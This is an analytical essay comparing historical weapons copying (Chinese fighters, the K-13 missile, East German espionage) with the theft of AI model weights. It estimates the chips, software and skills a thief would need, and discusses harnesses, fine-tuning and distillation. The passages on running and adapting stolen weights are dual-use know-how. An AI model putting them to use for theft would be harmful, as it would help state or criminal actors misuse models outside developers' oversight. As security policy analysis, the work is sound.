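An organization can be good at introducing and digesting technology without being able to make anything from it. Cheung calls the skills needed to introduce and digest technology "potential absorptive capacity" and those needed to make something from it "realized absorptive capacity."

China invested heavily in studying and applying technical information. According to a 2006 assessment, it had about 400 centers with around 50,000 staff to analyze and distribute scientific and technical information. Most of what they read was public. One study that Cheung cites suggests that open publications could supply at least 80 percent of the technical information China needed, leaving the rest to "special means". China also set up engineering centers and laboratories to help turn this information into products.

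China's most useful foreign help may have come from people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, China gained access to former Soviet weapons factories, scientists and engineers. Cheung thinks this may have moved parts of the Chinese defense industry forward by a generation or more, particularly in fighters, missiles and radar. Such contact could also pass on tacit knowledge. Cheung admits that the value of Chinese espionage is hard to judge because so much of it is secret.

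The main bottleneck was in the last step, because China lacked the advanced manufacturing needed to make precise parts. This agrees with the evidence from jet engines. But Cheung was more optimistic than Gilli and Gilli. In *The Chinese Defense Economy's Long March from Imitation to Innovation* (Cheung, 2010), he expected China eventually to join the top tier of military technological powers.

*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the American government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to this strategy. It also lists the difficulty of copying advanced technologies as one of the strategy's limits. A military can evidently gain a great deal from foreign technology without matching the leading military's best aircraft.

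### The K-13 missile

The Soviet Union quickly copied the American Sidewinder missile. In September 1958, Taiwanese fighters fired Sidewinders at Chinese aircraft over the Taiwan Strait. According to the usual account, one stuck in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot landed with it. China passed the missile to the Soviet Union, whose engineers had a copy, the K-13, in service within about three years. The US Navy had needed roughly ten years to take the Sidewinder from an idea to a working weapon.

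The Sidewinder was unusually easy to copy. It had few moving parts, and its electronics were no more complicated than those of a household radio. It steered toward the heat of an enemy's engine, so it did not need a large radar. It also came apart into sections, which let engineers study the heat seeker, warhead and rocket motor separately.

Some of the Sidewinder's cleverest ideas were easy to understand once somebody had seen them. For example, a missile that spins too fast is hard to steer. The Sidewinder controlled its spin with small notched wheels at the tips of its tail fins rather than with complicated electronics. Air rushing past made the wheels spin, and they resisted the missile's roll like gyroscopes. An engineer could learn this trick from a single captured missile.

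A missile also has to work only once, for less than a minute, so the K-13's makers could accept materials that would have worn out in a jet engine. They had experience too, since the Soviet Union was already making air-to-air missiles. Gennady Sokolovsky, a Soviet missile engineer, later compared the captured Sidewinder to a university course in building missiles.

The K-13 supports Farley's suggestion that guided weapons are easier to copy than stealth aircraft. It is also consistent with Gilli and Gilli's theory, which predicts that simple weapons should be easier to copy. But it shows that a weapon's date is a poor guide to how hard it is to copy, since the Sidewinder was more modern than the B-29 and took less time to copy.

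### East German industrial espionage

Single weapons can't show whether stealing technology helps a country overall. East Germany offers a better test because economists have studied what its spies sent home. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) examined the information that East German informants in the West provided between 1970 and 1989.

The study tested whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German rivals. It measured this with total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labor and capital. If a chemical plant produces more without extra workers or machines, for example, its total factor productivity has risen. The 2017 version of the study links the intelligence records to the productivity gap between East and West Germany in each sector.

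The East German industries that received more information from espionage narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

This was a large effect, but East Germany remained far behind. ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020), a summary from an American think tank, says West Germany was 3.6 times as productive by the end of the Cold War. If so, West Germany would have been about 4.2 times as productive without the twenty years of spying, because East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower.

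The estimate is inexact. ITIF, using the working paper, reports a loss of 10.3 percent without espionage. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives another figure, saying the average gap would have been 9.5 percent bigger without espionage. Some of the difference comes from how each source describes the gap. Any study of this kind also has to account for the possibility that planners sent both spies and investment to the industries they favored, in which case some of the effect attributed to espionage came from the investment.

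ITIF also says that the spying cost €11 million and produced gains of €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. That ratio probably overstates the return, because the €11 million can hardly include what East German laboratories and factories spent on putting the information to use. The earlier cases suggest that this spending is most of the cost.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality pieces of information. The effect was larger in industries already fairly close to West Germany's level, as the idea of absorptive capacity predicts.

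For the same reason, espionage is a poor replacement for a country's own research. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) comments that spying produced fewer breakthroughs than direct research. A government that cut its research budget to rely on spies would gradually lose the ability to use what the spies sent.

### What has changed since 2019

Gilli and Gilli's strongest example has weakened. J-20s flew with Chinese engines at the 2021 Zhuhai air show. In 2023, photographs appeared to show a J-20 flying with two WS-15s, the more powerful engine China had been developing for the fighter. China can therefore make engines good enough for its best fighter, but outsiders have little reliable evidence of how long these engines last or how they compare with American ones.

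Writers still disagree about how good the J-20 is as a whole aircraft. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) argues that the J-20 may be about as visible to radar as the F/A-18 Super Hornet, which is not a stealth aircraft, and that American F-22s and F-35s would outnumber it four to one. It adds that China has not put its planned stealth bomber, the H-20, into service. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* says that China has caught up with the West and even surpassed it, and cites Pakistan's claims to have shot down Indian aircraft in a fight where it used Chinese fighters and missiles. Both are opinion articles, and neither settles how good the J-20 is. The number of fighters depends on budgets as well as skill, and a success with Chinese missiles would fit Farley's view that China is better at guided weapons than at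 stealth.

A US Air Force analysis, reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), gives a different explanation for China's difficulties. It found that China attributes American success with stealth mainly to advanced technology, whereas the Air Force thinks success comes from using stealth as one part of a larger air operation. The Air Force is probably biased toward its own methods, but the point is reasonable. China could build an exact copy of the F-22 and still have to learn how to use it well with other aircraft.

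Chip-making machines are even harder to copy than fighter engines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls prevent China from buying them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen by reverse engineering the company's machines. The prototype could produce the light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

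These engineers could bring some of ASML's tacit knowledge with them. But hiring them does not give China the skills of workers at the outside suppliers ASML depends on, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the extremely precise mirrors for ASML's machines. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so China's progress and target dates are uncertain. ASML needed about eighteen years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China makes working chips by 2030, five years after its prototype, it will have moved much faster, although a few working chips are a long way from mass production.

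The record since 2019 suggests that complexity delays a determined, well-funded copier but does not stop it. Gilli and Gilli were right that China could not get a first-rate engine simply by stealing designs, and China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s. It is less clear that such an engine will remain out of China's reach.

Delay alone can keep a copier behind if the leader keeps developing new weapons. When China's J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, the United States had already had the F-35 in service for two years. China would have gained much more from the same aircraft if American development had stopped in 2005.

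## What it takes to run stolen model weights

China spent decades learning to make a first-rate fighter engine because its factories had to cast and drill the parts themselves. A thief who copies an AI model's weights (the numbers set by training) has no parts to make, because a computer can use the weights as they are. If running the model takes nothing more than the weights and a computer, the thief can use it right away.

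### The turnkey claim

RAND, an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft. RAND argued that weights combine everything that makes a leading model expensive: computing power, training data and research. Whoever copies the finished weights avoids these costs. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million and thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one year of work by a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing) on training GPT-4, and Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra.

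RAND thought the thief would then need only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its parts connect, and computing power for inference, or running the model. It put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, which average about three-quarters of a word. At half a cent per thousand, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. RAND also gives the cost as about $0.0065 per word, but it must have meant per thousand words.

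The report's lead author, Sella Nevo, discussed the claim in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said a thief would need "some machine learning understanding" and might not be able to work out the whole architecture from the weights, but he called these obstacles "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. He also pointed out that the developer could no longer monitor how anyone used the stolen copy.

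The half-cent figure assumes that the chips are busy. *Mixtral 8x7B on Fireworks* (2023), from Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for paying customers, explains that some models are cheap to run only under a heavy load. Idle chips cost nearly as much to own as busy ones, so an intelligence agency with a dozen analysts would pay far more per token than a company with a million customers. The agency would still pay very little compared with the cost of training.

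### No tolerances to miss

A weights file is a long string of ones and zeros that can be copied exactly, whereas Soviet mills could not exactly match the B-29's aluminum skin. Anyone can check a copy by comparing its checksum, a short number calculated from every digit in the file, with the original's. If the checksums differ, the file can be copied again.

Model weight files can run to terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. Developers try to prevent such access, so the hard part for a thief is getting to the files.

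Weights also keep working after being rounded much more coarsely than the parts of a jet engine could be. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values. To save memory, people who run models commonly round the weights to 8 bits or even 4, a process called quantization. Four bits allow only 16 values, although the software also stores scaling numbers that stretch those values to fit each group of weights. Fireworks AI reported that one 8-bit format had almost no effect on quality.

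Running stolen weights still depends on precise manufacturing, but the chip maker does that work and sells the chips to thousands of customers. The chip is black-boxed, like the PCR machine. A country that could neither buy good chips nor make them would again be held back by manufacturing tolerances, which are finer for chips than for any fighter engine.

### What a weights file leaves to its holder

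Running a model takes the same four inputs as building a bomb or a laser, but most of them are much easier to get.

| Input | For running a model | Where users of open-weight models get it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Weights, architecture, tokenizer | The developer publishes them |
| Equipment and materials | Chips with enough memory, electricity | They buy or rent them |
| Skill | Operators who can set up the inference code and notice faults | Free software and published instructions replace much of it |
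| Organization | A small team for one copy, far more for use at scale | They have to supply it themselves |

The tokenizer is a program that turns text into numbered tokens and turns the model's output back into text. Its numbering has to match the one the developer used in training. If it gave "bomber" the number that meant "butter" in training, the model would process a prompt about a bomber as one about butter.

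The inference code carries out the model's calculations and divides them among the chips. Many people use vLLM, a free package, for this. When the French company Mistral published Mistral Large 3, it told users which version of vLLM to install, supplied the tokenizer as a software library, and gave them a simple command to start the model.

Even with this help, small mistakes can cause trouble. Prem AI's *How to Self-Host Mistral Large 3*, a vendor's guide, lists three settings that tell vLLM to use Mistral's own formats. If an operator leaves them out, vLLM splits the text differently and gives worse answers without showing an error message. According to vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, older versions of the package load that model but fail when it tries to use tools. Hugging Face's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B NVFP4*, a page on the main site for sharing models, reports that recent versions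 of vLLM needed a small configuration file that Mistral had not supplied. The person who uploaded this version of the model had to make one from another file.

These faults resemble the overly long wire that kept the TEA laser from working, since nobody would guess them from a general description of the model. They can also be explained in a sentence, and users of open models post the explanations online. But the holder of a stolen model would have to find its particular faults without asking anyone. Silent faults would be the most troublesome, because an operator who had never seen the model working properly might assume a poor answer was the best it could do.

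### Fitting a trillion weights into memory

The amount of memory a model needs is easy to estimate:

memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because it is very large and its size is public. Mistral (2026) gives its total as 1.05 trillion parameters, which here means weights. Mistral offered a preview of the model through its own service on 6 October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company published the weights on 29 October, so anyone can now download them.

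A common type of server holds eight chips with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB altogether.

| Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | Left over on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (16 bits) | 2,100 GB | Does not fit |
| 1 (8 bits) | 1,050 GB | 78 GB |
| 0.5 (4 bits) | 525 GB | 603 GB |

The model needs the leftover memory to store intermediate results for each token it reads, so that it does not have to calculate them again. Longer documents and additional users take more memory. With only 78 GB to spare, the server could run the model at one byte per weight but could not serve many people with long documents at the same time.

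Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its weights, about 5 percent, for each token. Its designers divided much of the model into 128 "experts", and only four of these, plus one shared expert, process each token. This saves much computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded.

Published instructions for Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, agree with the formula. At two bytes each, its weights would take 1,350 GB, and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* confirms that this version needs more than one server. At one byte each, they take 675 GB, and vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends a single server with eight of the 141 GB chips. A 4-bit version runs on four newer chips, but vLLM's developers found that it did worse on texts longer than 64,000 tokens. For Mistral Large 4, all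 of Mistral's examples use eight chips, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

Running eight chips for a year uses eight GPU-years, while OpenAI needed thousands to train GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the models and chips differ, but the gap is far too big for that to matter. Few governments would find it hard to get eight chips. Developers rarely publish the size of their largest closed models, so these may need several servers, but even fifty would be a small purchase for a state.

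### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023, Meta announced the LLaMA family of models and offered the weights to approved researchers. Within days, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Vice called this the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked, as quoted in Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

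Outsiders had LLaMA running almost immediately. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a post from 4 March, about a day after the leak, by a user who had loaded the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, into about 22 GB of memory. Analytics India Magazine reported that others needed close to 30 GB at first, but that over that weekend they used an existing software library to fit the model onto a single consumer graphics card.

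On 10 March, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a laptop with 4-bit weights. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Gerganov wrote in his notes that he had "hacked" it together in an evening. Willison had the 13-billion-weight model on his own laptop by the next day. Meta's researchers had reported that this model beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on most tests. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023), he wrote that he had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a model of that class on his own hardware.

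Others soon got the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, and on a phone. The Raspberry Pi took about ten seconds per token, so a 300-word answer would have taken more than an hour. The same answer would have taken almost three hours on the phone.

The memory formula underestimates the size of Willison's files. At half a byte per weight, the two models he ran should have taken 3.5 GB and 6.5 GB, but the files were 4 GB and just under 8 GB, because compressed formats store more than the bare weights. If Mistral Large 4 needed a similar amount of extra space, it would take 600 to 650 GB instead of 525 GB, which would still leave plenty of room on the server.

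The people who ran LLaMA had a lot of help, including a paper about the models and a public code repository, both published by Meta. Gerganov also had plenty of absorptive capacity, because he had adapted an OpenAI speech model in the same way before his evening of work on LLaMA. In *Llama drama as Meta's mega language model leaks*, The Register warned that getting the model running was not straightforward for people without experience of such systems. That was fair in the first week, but the same article said LLaMA needed hundreds of thousands of gigabytes of storage, when the four models together had 118 billion weights, or about 236 GB at two bytes each.

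The other well-known leak involved Miqu, a Mistral model that appeared on Hugging Face in early 2024. According to Nevo, Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a client. Miqu was similar to one of the larger models that Mistral sold access to but had not published. This leak is weaker evidence than the LLaMA leak about how quickly a stranger could run stolen weights, because Mistral had already been distributing the model to clients.

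Nevo did not consider either case a serious security failure. Meta gave LLaMA to almost anyone who asked, he said, and neither company had guarded its model closely. Publicly known cases are a poor guide to how often states steal weights, because a state that stole a closely guarded model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice for a long time. The hackers behind the SolarWinds attack, which Nevo attributes to Russian intelligence, spent about 14 months inside government and company networks before anyone found them.

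### Weights without instructions

Mistral's publicity stunt for its new model, Mixtral, was a better test of how useful undocumented weights are. On 8 December 2023, the company posted a link to an 87 GB download containing the model, with no explanation. According to Willison, *Mixtral of experts* provided the full description three days later.

Fireworks AI says its engineers had working inference code four hours after the download appeared. They worked out the model's design from the parameter names. A weights file holds many tables of numbers, each with a name and a size, and the name often shows which part of the model the table belongs to. Fireworks AI offered the model to the public the same evening and had adapted it for conversation by the next day.

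This account comes from the company, which was advertising its speed. The task was also fairly easy, because Mixtral's main novelty was its use of experts, a technique researchers already knew, and Fireworks AI could add it to an inference system it had already built. Others found the first weekend harder. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes people scrambling to work out how to test Mixtral fairly before the standard software packages supported it the following Monday.

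The leading closed models could be considerably harder to run. Their developers may use parts that nobody has described publicly, give them names that mean nothing to outsiders, or arrange the weights to suit their own software and chips. Some necessary facts may not be in the tables. For example, someone could tell from the tables of Mistral Large 4 that it has 128 experts, but not whether it uses four or eight of them for each token, because the number and size of the tables would be the same either way.

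A thief would still have several advantages over the builders of the TEA laser. Each attempt to run the model takes minutes and costs almost nothing. A badly wrong guess usually produces gibberish, so the thief notices it at once. And if the developer sells access to the model, the thief can compare the copy's answers with the original's, as Tupolev's team compared each Soviet part with the American one.

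The thief may also have a description of the model's architecture. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is far less information and many more employees need to know it. Lacking that description would probably delay a capable team by days or weeks. This is a guess based on one easy case, and a model with an unfamiliar design could take longer.

### The time a running copy saves

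A government that wants a capable AI model can download one for free that is only slightly worse than the one it might steal, because companies keep publishing the weights of good models. Soviet engineers had no such alternative to the B-29. Stealing a better model saves roughly the time until a published model, or one the government trains itself, is as good, minus the time it takes to get the stolen copy working.

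The best published models are still behind the best closed ones. Mistral reports a blind test in which people comparing pieces of code preferred Mistral Large 4 to each of three leading open-weight rivals, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, to Mistral Large 4 in 78 percent of comparisons. The result is credible because Mistral had an interest in reporting a better one. However, the test covered only code, and it does not show how long published models take to catch up.

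Nevo thought that stealing a model might give an attacker "years of advantage". That would be right for a country that could not otherwise get anything close to it. A country that can use open-weight models would save years only if those models remained years behind the closed ones.

Stolen weights also go out of date. After Mistral released its preview of Large 4, it trained the model for three more weeks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, rose from 28 to 41 percent, and it used 30 percent fewer output tokens. Anyone who had copied the weights on the day of the preview would have been well behind by the end of the month. Nevo thinks falling behind matters mainly in competition between countries. He worries more about somebody using a model to do great harm, and a model that can do that still can after its developer releases a better one.

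### The same weights in two harnesses

A weights file also comes without the harness, the software around the model. One result suggests that the harness can matter a great deal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so a model has to explore each one and remember what it has learned.

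Context management is the part of a harness that decides which text the model sees. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task soon produces more than that. If the harness drops notes the model still needs, the model may repeat an experiment it has already done or lose a rule it has worked out. The same weights can therefore produce very different results depending on how the harness manages context.

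A thief who took only Astra's weights would therefore not automatically get the 99.9 percent score. But Astra scored 62.7 percent with a harness designed to work with any company's models, so a thief with ordinary software might still get more than half of the benefit on this test. The 37-point gap is not lasting protection, because a harness is ordinary code that engineers can also steal, or write themselves and improve by trial and error.

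The comparison also comes from a single test, chosen partly because it is hard for AI models, and context management probably matters most in long tasks like this one. A thief would need hardly any harness to get a chemistry question answered or a document translated, but would need a good one, matched to the model, to have it spend days breaking into computer networks. A small mismatch can leave a model able to produce text but unable to use tools. Older versions of vLLM, for example, could load Mistral Small 4 but could not handle its requests for tools.

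### From one copy to thousands

A single server is enough for a small group of users, but much of what a state might want from AI would take far more servers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one of its internal platforms was running about 30,000 agents at once (an agent is a model working through a task in a harness with little supervision).

The number of agents does not determine how many chips they used, because one server can run many agents and some of them will be waiting for a program to finish. As a rough illustration, suppose each agent running on Mistral Large 4 needs 5 GB of working memory. At one byte per weight, a server has room for 15 agents, so 30,000 agents would need 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. At half a byte per weight, a server has room for about 120 agents, so they would need about 250 servers, or 2,000 chips. A server might become too slow before it ran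 out of memory, which would raise these totals. Even the lower total is 250 times as many chips as a single copy needs.

Good engineering also becomes more valuable at this scale, and the weights don't include the developer's methods for running the model efficiently. Fireworks AI got Mixtral running in four hours but spent the next few days making it fast. If a thief's software were half as fast as the developer's, the thief would need twice as many chips for the same work. That would mean one extra server to run a single copy, but thousands of extra chips to run 30,000 agents.

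A state that already has large data centers could use them to run the stolen model instead of its own, gaining the difference in quality without buying more chips. A state without them could run the model but would lack the capacity to meet demand for it. Export controls on chips can therefore limit what a thief does with stolen weights, even though they can hardly stop one copy from running.

We also cannot infer from Anthropic's figure how many agents a thief would want. An AI developer can use tens of thousands because it has an enormous amount of programming and research to do, and staff who know how to divide the work and check the results. An intelligence agency searching for weaknesses in a rival's networks might want only a few hundred.

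### Firms that have access but no profit

Organizations that have legally bought access to AI offer some evidence of how hard it is to use well. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit remained at 37 percent.

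Unlike a thief, these firms could call the developer for help, use its harness, and switch to a newer model when it came out. If most of them still reported no effect on profit, getting a good model was probably not their main difficulty. An insurance company whose AI agents can read claims in seconds gains little if each claim still waits a week for a manager's approval.

But the survey is weak evidence of how much a thief would benefit. Firms may be unable to trace a change in profit to AI, and those that began using agents recently may not have had time to benefit. The survey covers businesses, while a state might want military plans, propaganda or access to foreign computers, none of which appears in operating profit.

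A government trying to make its whole economy more productive would face much the same problem as these companies, but in thousands of workplaces at once. A unit of thirty hackers would have much less to reorganize. The unit could use a stolen model for one task, see within days whether it was breaking into more computers than before, and change its methods if it wasn't.

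## What model weights leave out, and whether the model can supply it

A government that only wants to run a stolen model can start with a few servers and free software. To build the next model, it needs to know how the developer made the stolen one, and the weights contain little of that knowledge. Tupolev's engineers had a similar problem because they had the B-29 but not Boeing's calculations. Unlike a bomber, though, an AI model can answer questions and write code, so it might help the government work out what is missing.

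### What the developer knows

**Algorithmic insight** is knowledge of how to train or run models better. Developers hold it in code, documents and their employees' heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, divide these insights into three groups:

- training insights, such as a better architecture or a better way of cleaning data;
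- post-training insights, such as using people's ratings of answers to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant;
- inference insights, which make a finished model cheaper to run or get better work out of it, and which include the design of harnesses.

The weights file also leaves out the training data and any record of what the developer collected, what it discarded and how it mixed the rest. The holder may be able to get the model to repeat some passages it has memorized, but these would be only a small part of the data.

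Some parts of the training recipe leave no visible trace in the finished weights. For example, developers often limit the size of each adjustment to the weights, because one huge adjustment can undo a lot of earlier progress. Someone who has only the finished weights can't see what the limit was, or whether there was one. This technique is public, but a leading developer presumably has others that it has never published.

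A thief can also copy a mistake without noticing it. In 2022, researchers showed that some developers had used their computing power inefficiently by training models that were too large on too little data. A thief who had stolen one of these models a year earlier could have counted its weights, but the count would not have shown that a smaller model trained on more data would have been better with the same computing power.

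The file also omits the experiments that failed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The gap suggests that the final run was a small part of the total effort, but it does not measure the cost of failed experiments, because the same hardware can train other models and serve customers.

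Knowing what worked is still valuable, as it was for the Soviet bomb designers. Whoever holds stolen weights knows that a model with their size and architecture can be very good.

### Research taste

The hardest thing to steal may be what researchers call taste, the judgment of which experiments to try next. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2016 that doctoral students learn it from their advisers. When a student suggests a problem, the adviser gets excited or loses interest depending on how important and difficult the problem seems and how it fits with earlier work. After enough of these conversations, the student begins to make similar judgments alone.

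Choosing which problems to research takes tacit knowledge of the kind Polanyi described. He thought that greater discoveries required more of it. A spy could copy a laboratory's list of planned experiments, but not the researchers' ability to use the results to plan the next ones. Recruiting an experienced researcher would work better, provided the thief trusted the recruit. The Soviet Union made limited use of atomic spies who moved there, partly because it did not trust them.

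It is less clear how much leading laboratories differ in taste. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, reported in 2020 that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley had much better taste than beginners, and that professors had better taste still. But a rival laboratory also employs people with years of experience. If they choose experiments nearly as well as the leader's staff, the rival would lose very little by being unable to steal taste.

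Taste would also matter less if better models came almost entirely from more computing power, but RAND's figures suggest that methods matter too. Better algorithms have roughly tripled what developers get from a given amount of computing each year, while the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these amount to about a 15-fold increase each year. A developer that kept expanding its computing at that pace but stopped improving its methods would get only the fivefold increase.

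### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Some of the most valuable insights are much easier to steal than taste, or than a skill like making jet turbine blades, which nobody could pass on in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on AI and security. Participants said that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the design used in most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

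Developers have trouble guarding such ideas because many employees need them for their work. RAND's main remedy is to divide staff into compartments so that few people know everything. The strictest version includes isolated buildings, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. It would also stop researchers from freely combining ideas from different teams, so a developer that tried to keep its insights from the most capable spy agencies might slow its own research.

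RAND argues that some insights are worth more than any single model, because a thief can use them in every model it trains later. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had stolen this method before publication would have gained no model to run, but it could have made all its own models more useful. That advantage would have lasted until other developers discovered the method or its inventors published it. RAND expects some insights to stay valuable for only weeks and others for years.

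### Studying, retraining and distilling the model

The holder of stolen weights can learn part of the recipe by studying them. For example, if the developer has invented a new kind of component, the holder may be able to work out what it does and use it in other models. This kind of reverse engineering works better for the model's structure than for how it was trained.

A holder can also train the model further, for example on military documents in its own language. This needn't mean changing every weight. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves each original table of weights W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

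new table = W + B × A

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. If B has 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 10,000 columns, together they contain 320,000 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many as W. The holder trains only the numbers in A and B. The computer still has to hold and run the whole model, but this training takes far less memory than adjusting every weight would.

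Distillation uses the stolen model as a teacher to train another model, the student. At each point in a text, the teacher calculates how likely every possible next token is, and training pushes the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. If the teacher gives "bomber" a probability of 70 percent, "aircraft" 25 percent and "butter" almost zero, the student learns that "aircraft" was a reasonable choice and "butter" was not. It could not learn this from a text that shows only the chosen word, "bomber". Paying customers of a closed model usually see only the text, and the developer can cut off anyone it suspects of distilling. Someone who holds the weights gets all the probabilities, and the developer cannot cut off their access.

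Distillation can give a thief a smaller, cheaper model, or improve one the thief has already built. RAND lists it among the methods that helped DeepSeek compete with American models while using much less computing power. But a model trained only to imitate another usually ends up somewhat worse than the original, so distillation alone is a poor way to overtake the developer.

To go further, the holder needs some way to recognize answers better than the model's usual ones. In programming, the holder could have the model write a hundred solutions to a problem, run tests to find the few that work, and train the model on those. This can make the model better than the stolen original, but the holder has to supply the problems, the tests and a great deal of computing. Tests for good military strategy or promising research ideas are also much harder to write.

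### How a stolen model ages

The research organization Epoch AI tracks how quickly new models overtake old ones, using an index that combines many tests of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

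A model remains nearly as useful after it loses first place. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is less than two points in seven weeks. A thief who stole the leading model would soon have the second-best one, but few users would notice the difference.

The gap between closed and published models is a better guide to how much time the theft saved. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, with a gap of 8 points. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4.

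The two measures of the gap give different estimates of how much time a stolen model saves. It saves about four months if open-weight models stay four months behind, but about seven if they have to gain 8 points at 14 points a year. OpenAI took more than eight months to make a gain of about the same size, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A reasonable estimate for somebody who just wants to use the model is therefore four to eight months, minus the time it takes to get the copy running. The scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, so a more exact figure would be misleading.

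This estimate depends on companies continuing to publish good models. If they stopped, a stolen model would save its holder more time. The estimate also measures general ability, and a closed model might have a longer lead in a specialty such as breaking into computer networks.

A stolen model also saves the thief less money as it ages. Between 2012 and 2023, according to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took $100 million worth of computing to train would take about $35 million worth a year later, even if chips did not get cheaper. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, adds that hardware also improves and knowledge spreads, so over time more groups can afford to reproduce an ability that somebody has already demonstrated. If a model could help people do serious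 harm, stealing it would mainly let them do so sooner. A few months might still be very important if defenders needed that time to prepare.

### Laboratories, states and small groups

The value of a theft depends heavily on the thief. According to RAND, insights are useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to act on them. Suppose a new training method halves the computing a model needs. A laboratory with 100,000 chips can now do work that would have taken 200,000. A group with eight chips can do the work of sixteen, which is still too few to train a leading model, so its best option might be to sell the secret.

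| Thief | Use of stolen weights | Use of stolen insights |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory near the frontier | A somewhat better model to run, and a teacher for its own models | Can improve every model it trains from then on |
| State with many chips but few AI researchers | A better model to run at scale | Little, until it finds people who can apply them |
| Small group without a laboratory | A better model for a few tasks | Almost none, unless it can sell them |

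China is the clearest example of a country with laboratories near the frontier. According to Epoch AI, its best models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A Chinese laboratory that stole the best American weights could use that model without waiting to catch up, but it would still have to train the next one with its own methods unless it had also stolen better ones. It has the staff to study the weights and the chips to distill them, so it could learn more from them than the other thieves.

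The usual rule about absorptive capacity, that the thieves who already know the most gain the most, therefore applies to stolen weapons designs and AI insights but not to weights. A group with no laboratory can get nearly the same answers from a copy of the weights as an experienced laboratory can. The group also gets a model it could never have built, whereas the laboratory would probably have trained an equally good one within a year. But the group could have downloaded a published model only a few months behind the stolen one, so it gains much less than it would if its only alternative were to build its own.

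### Claude's work at Anthropic

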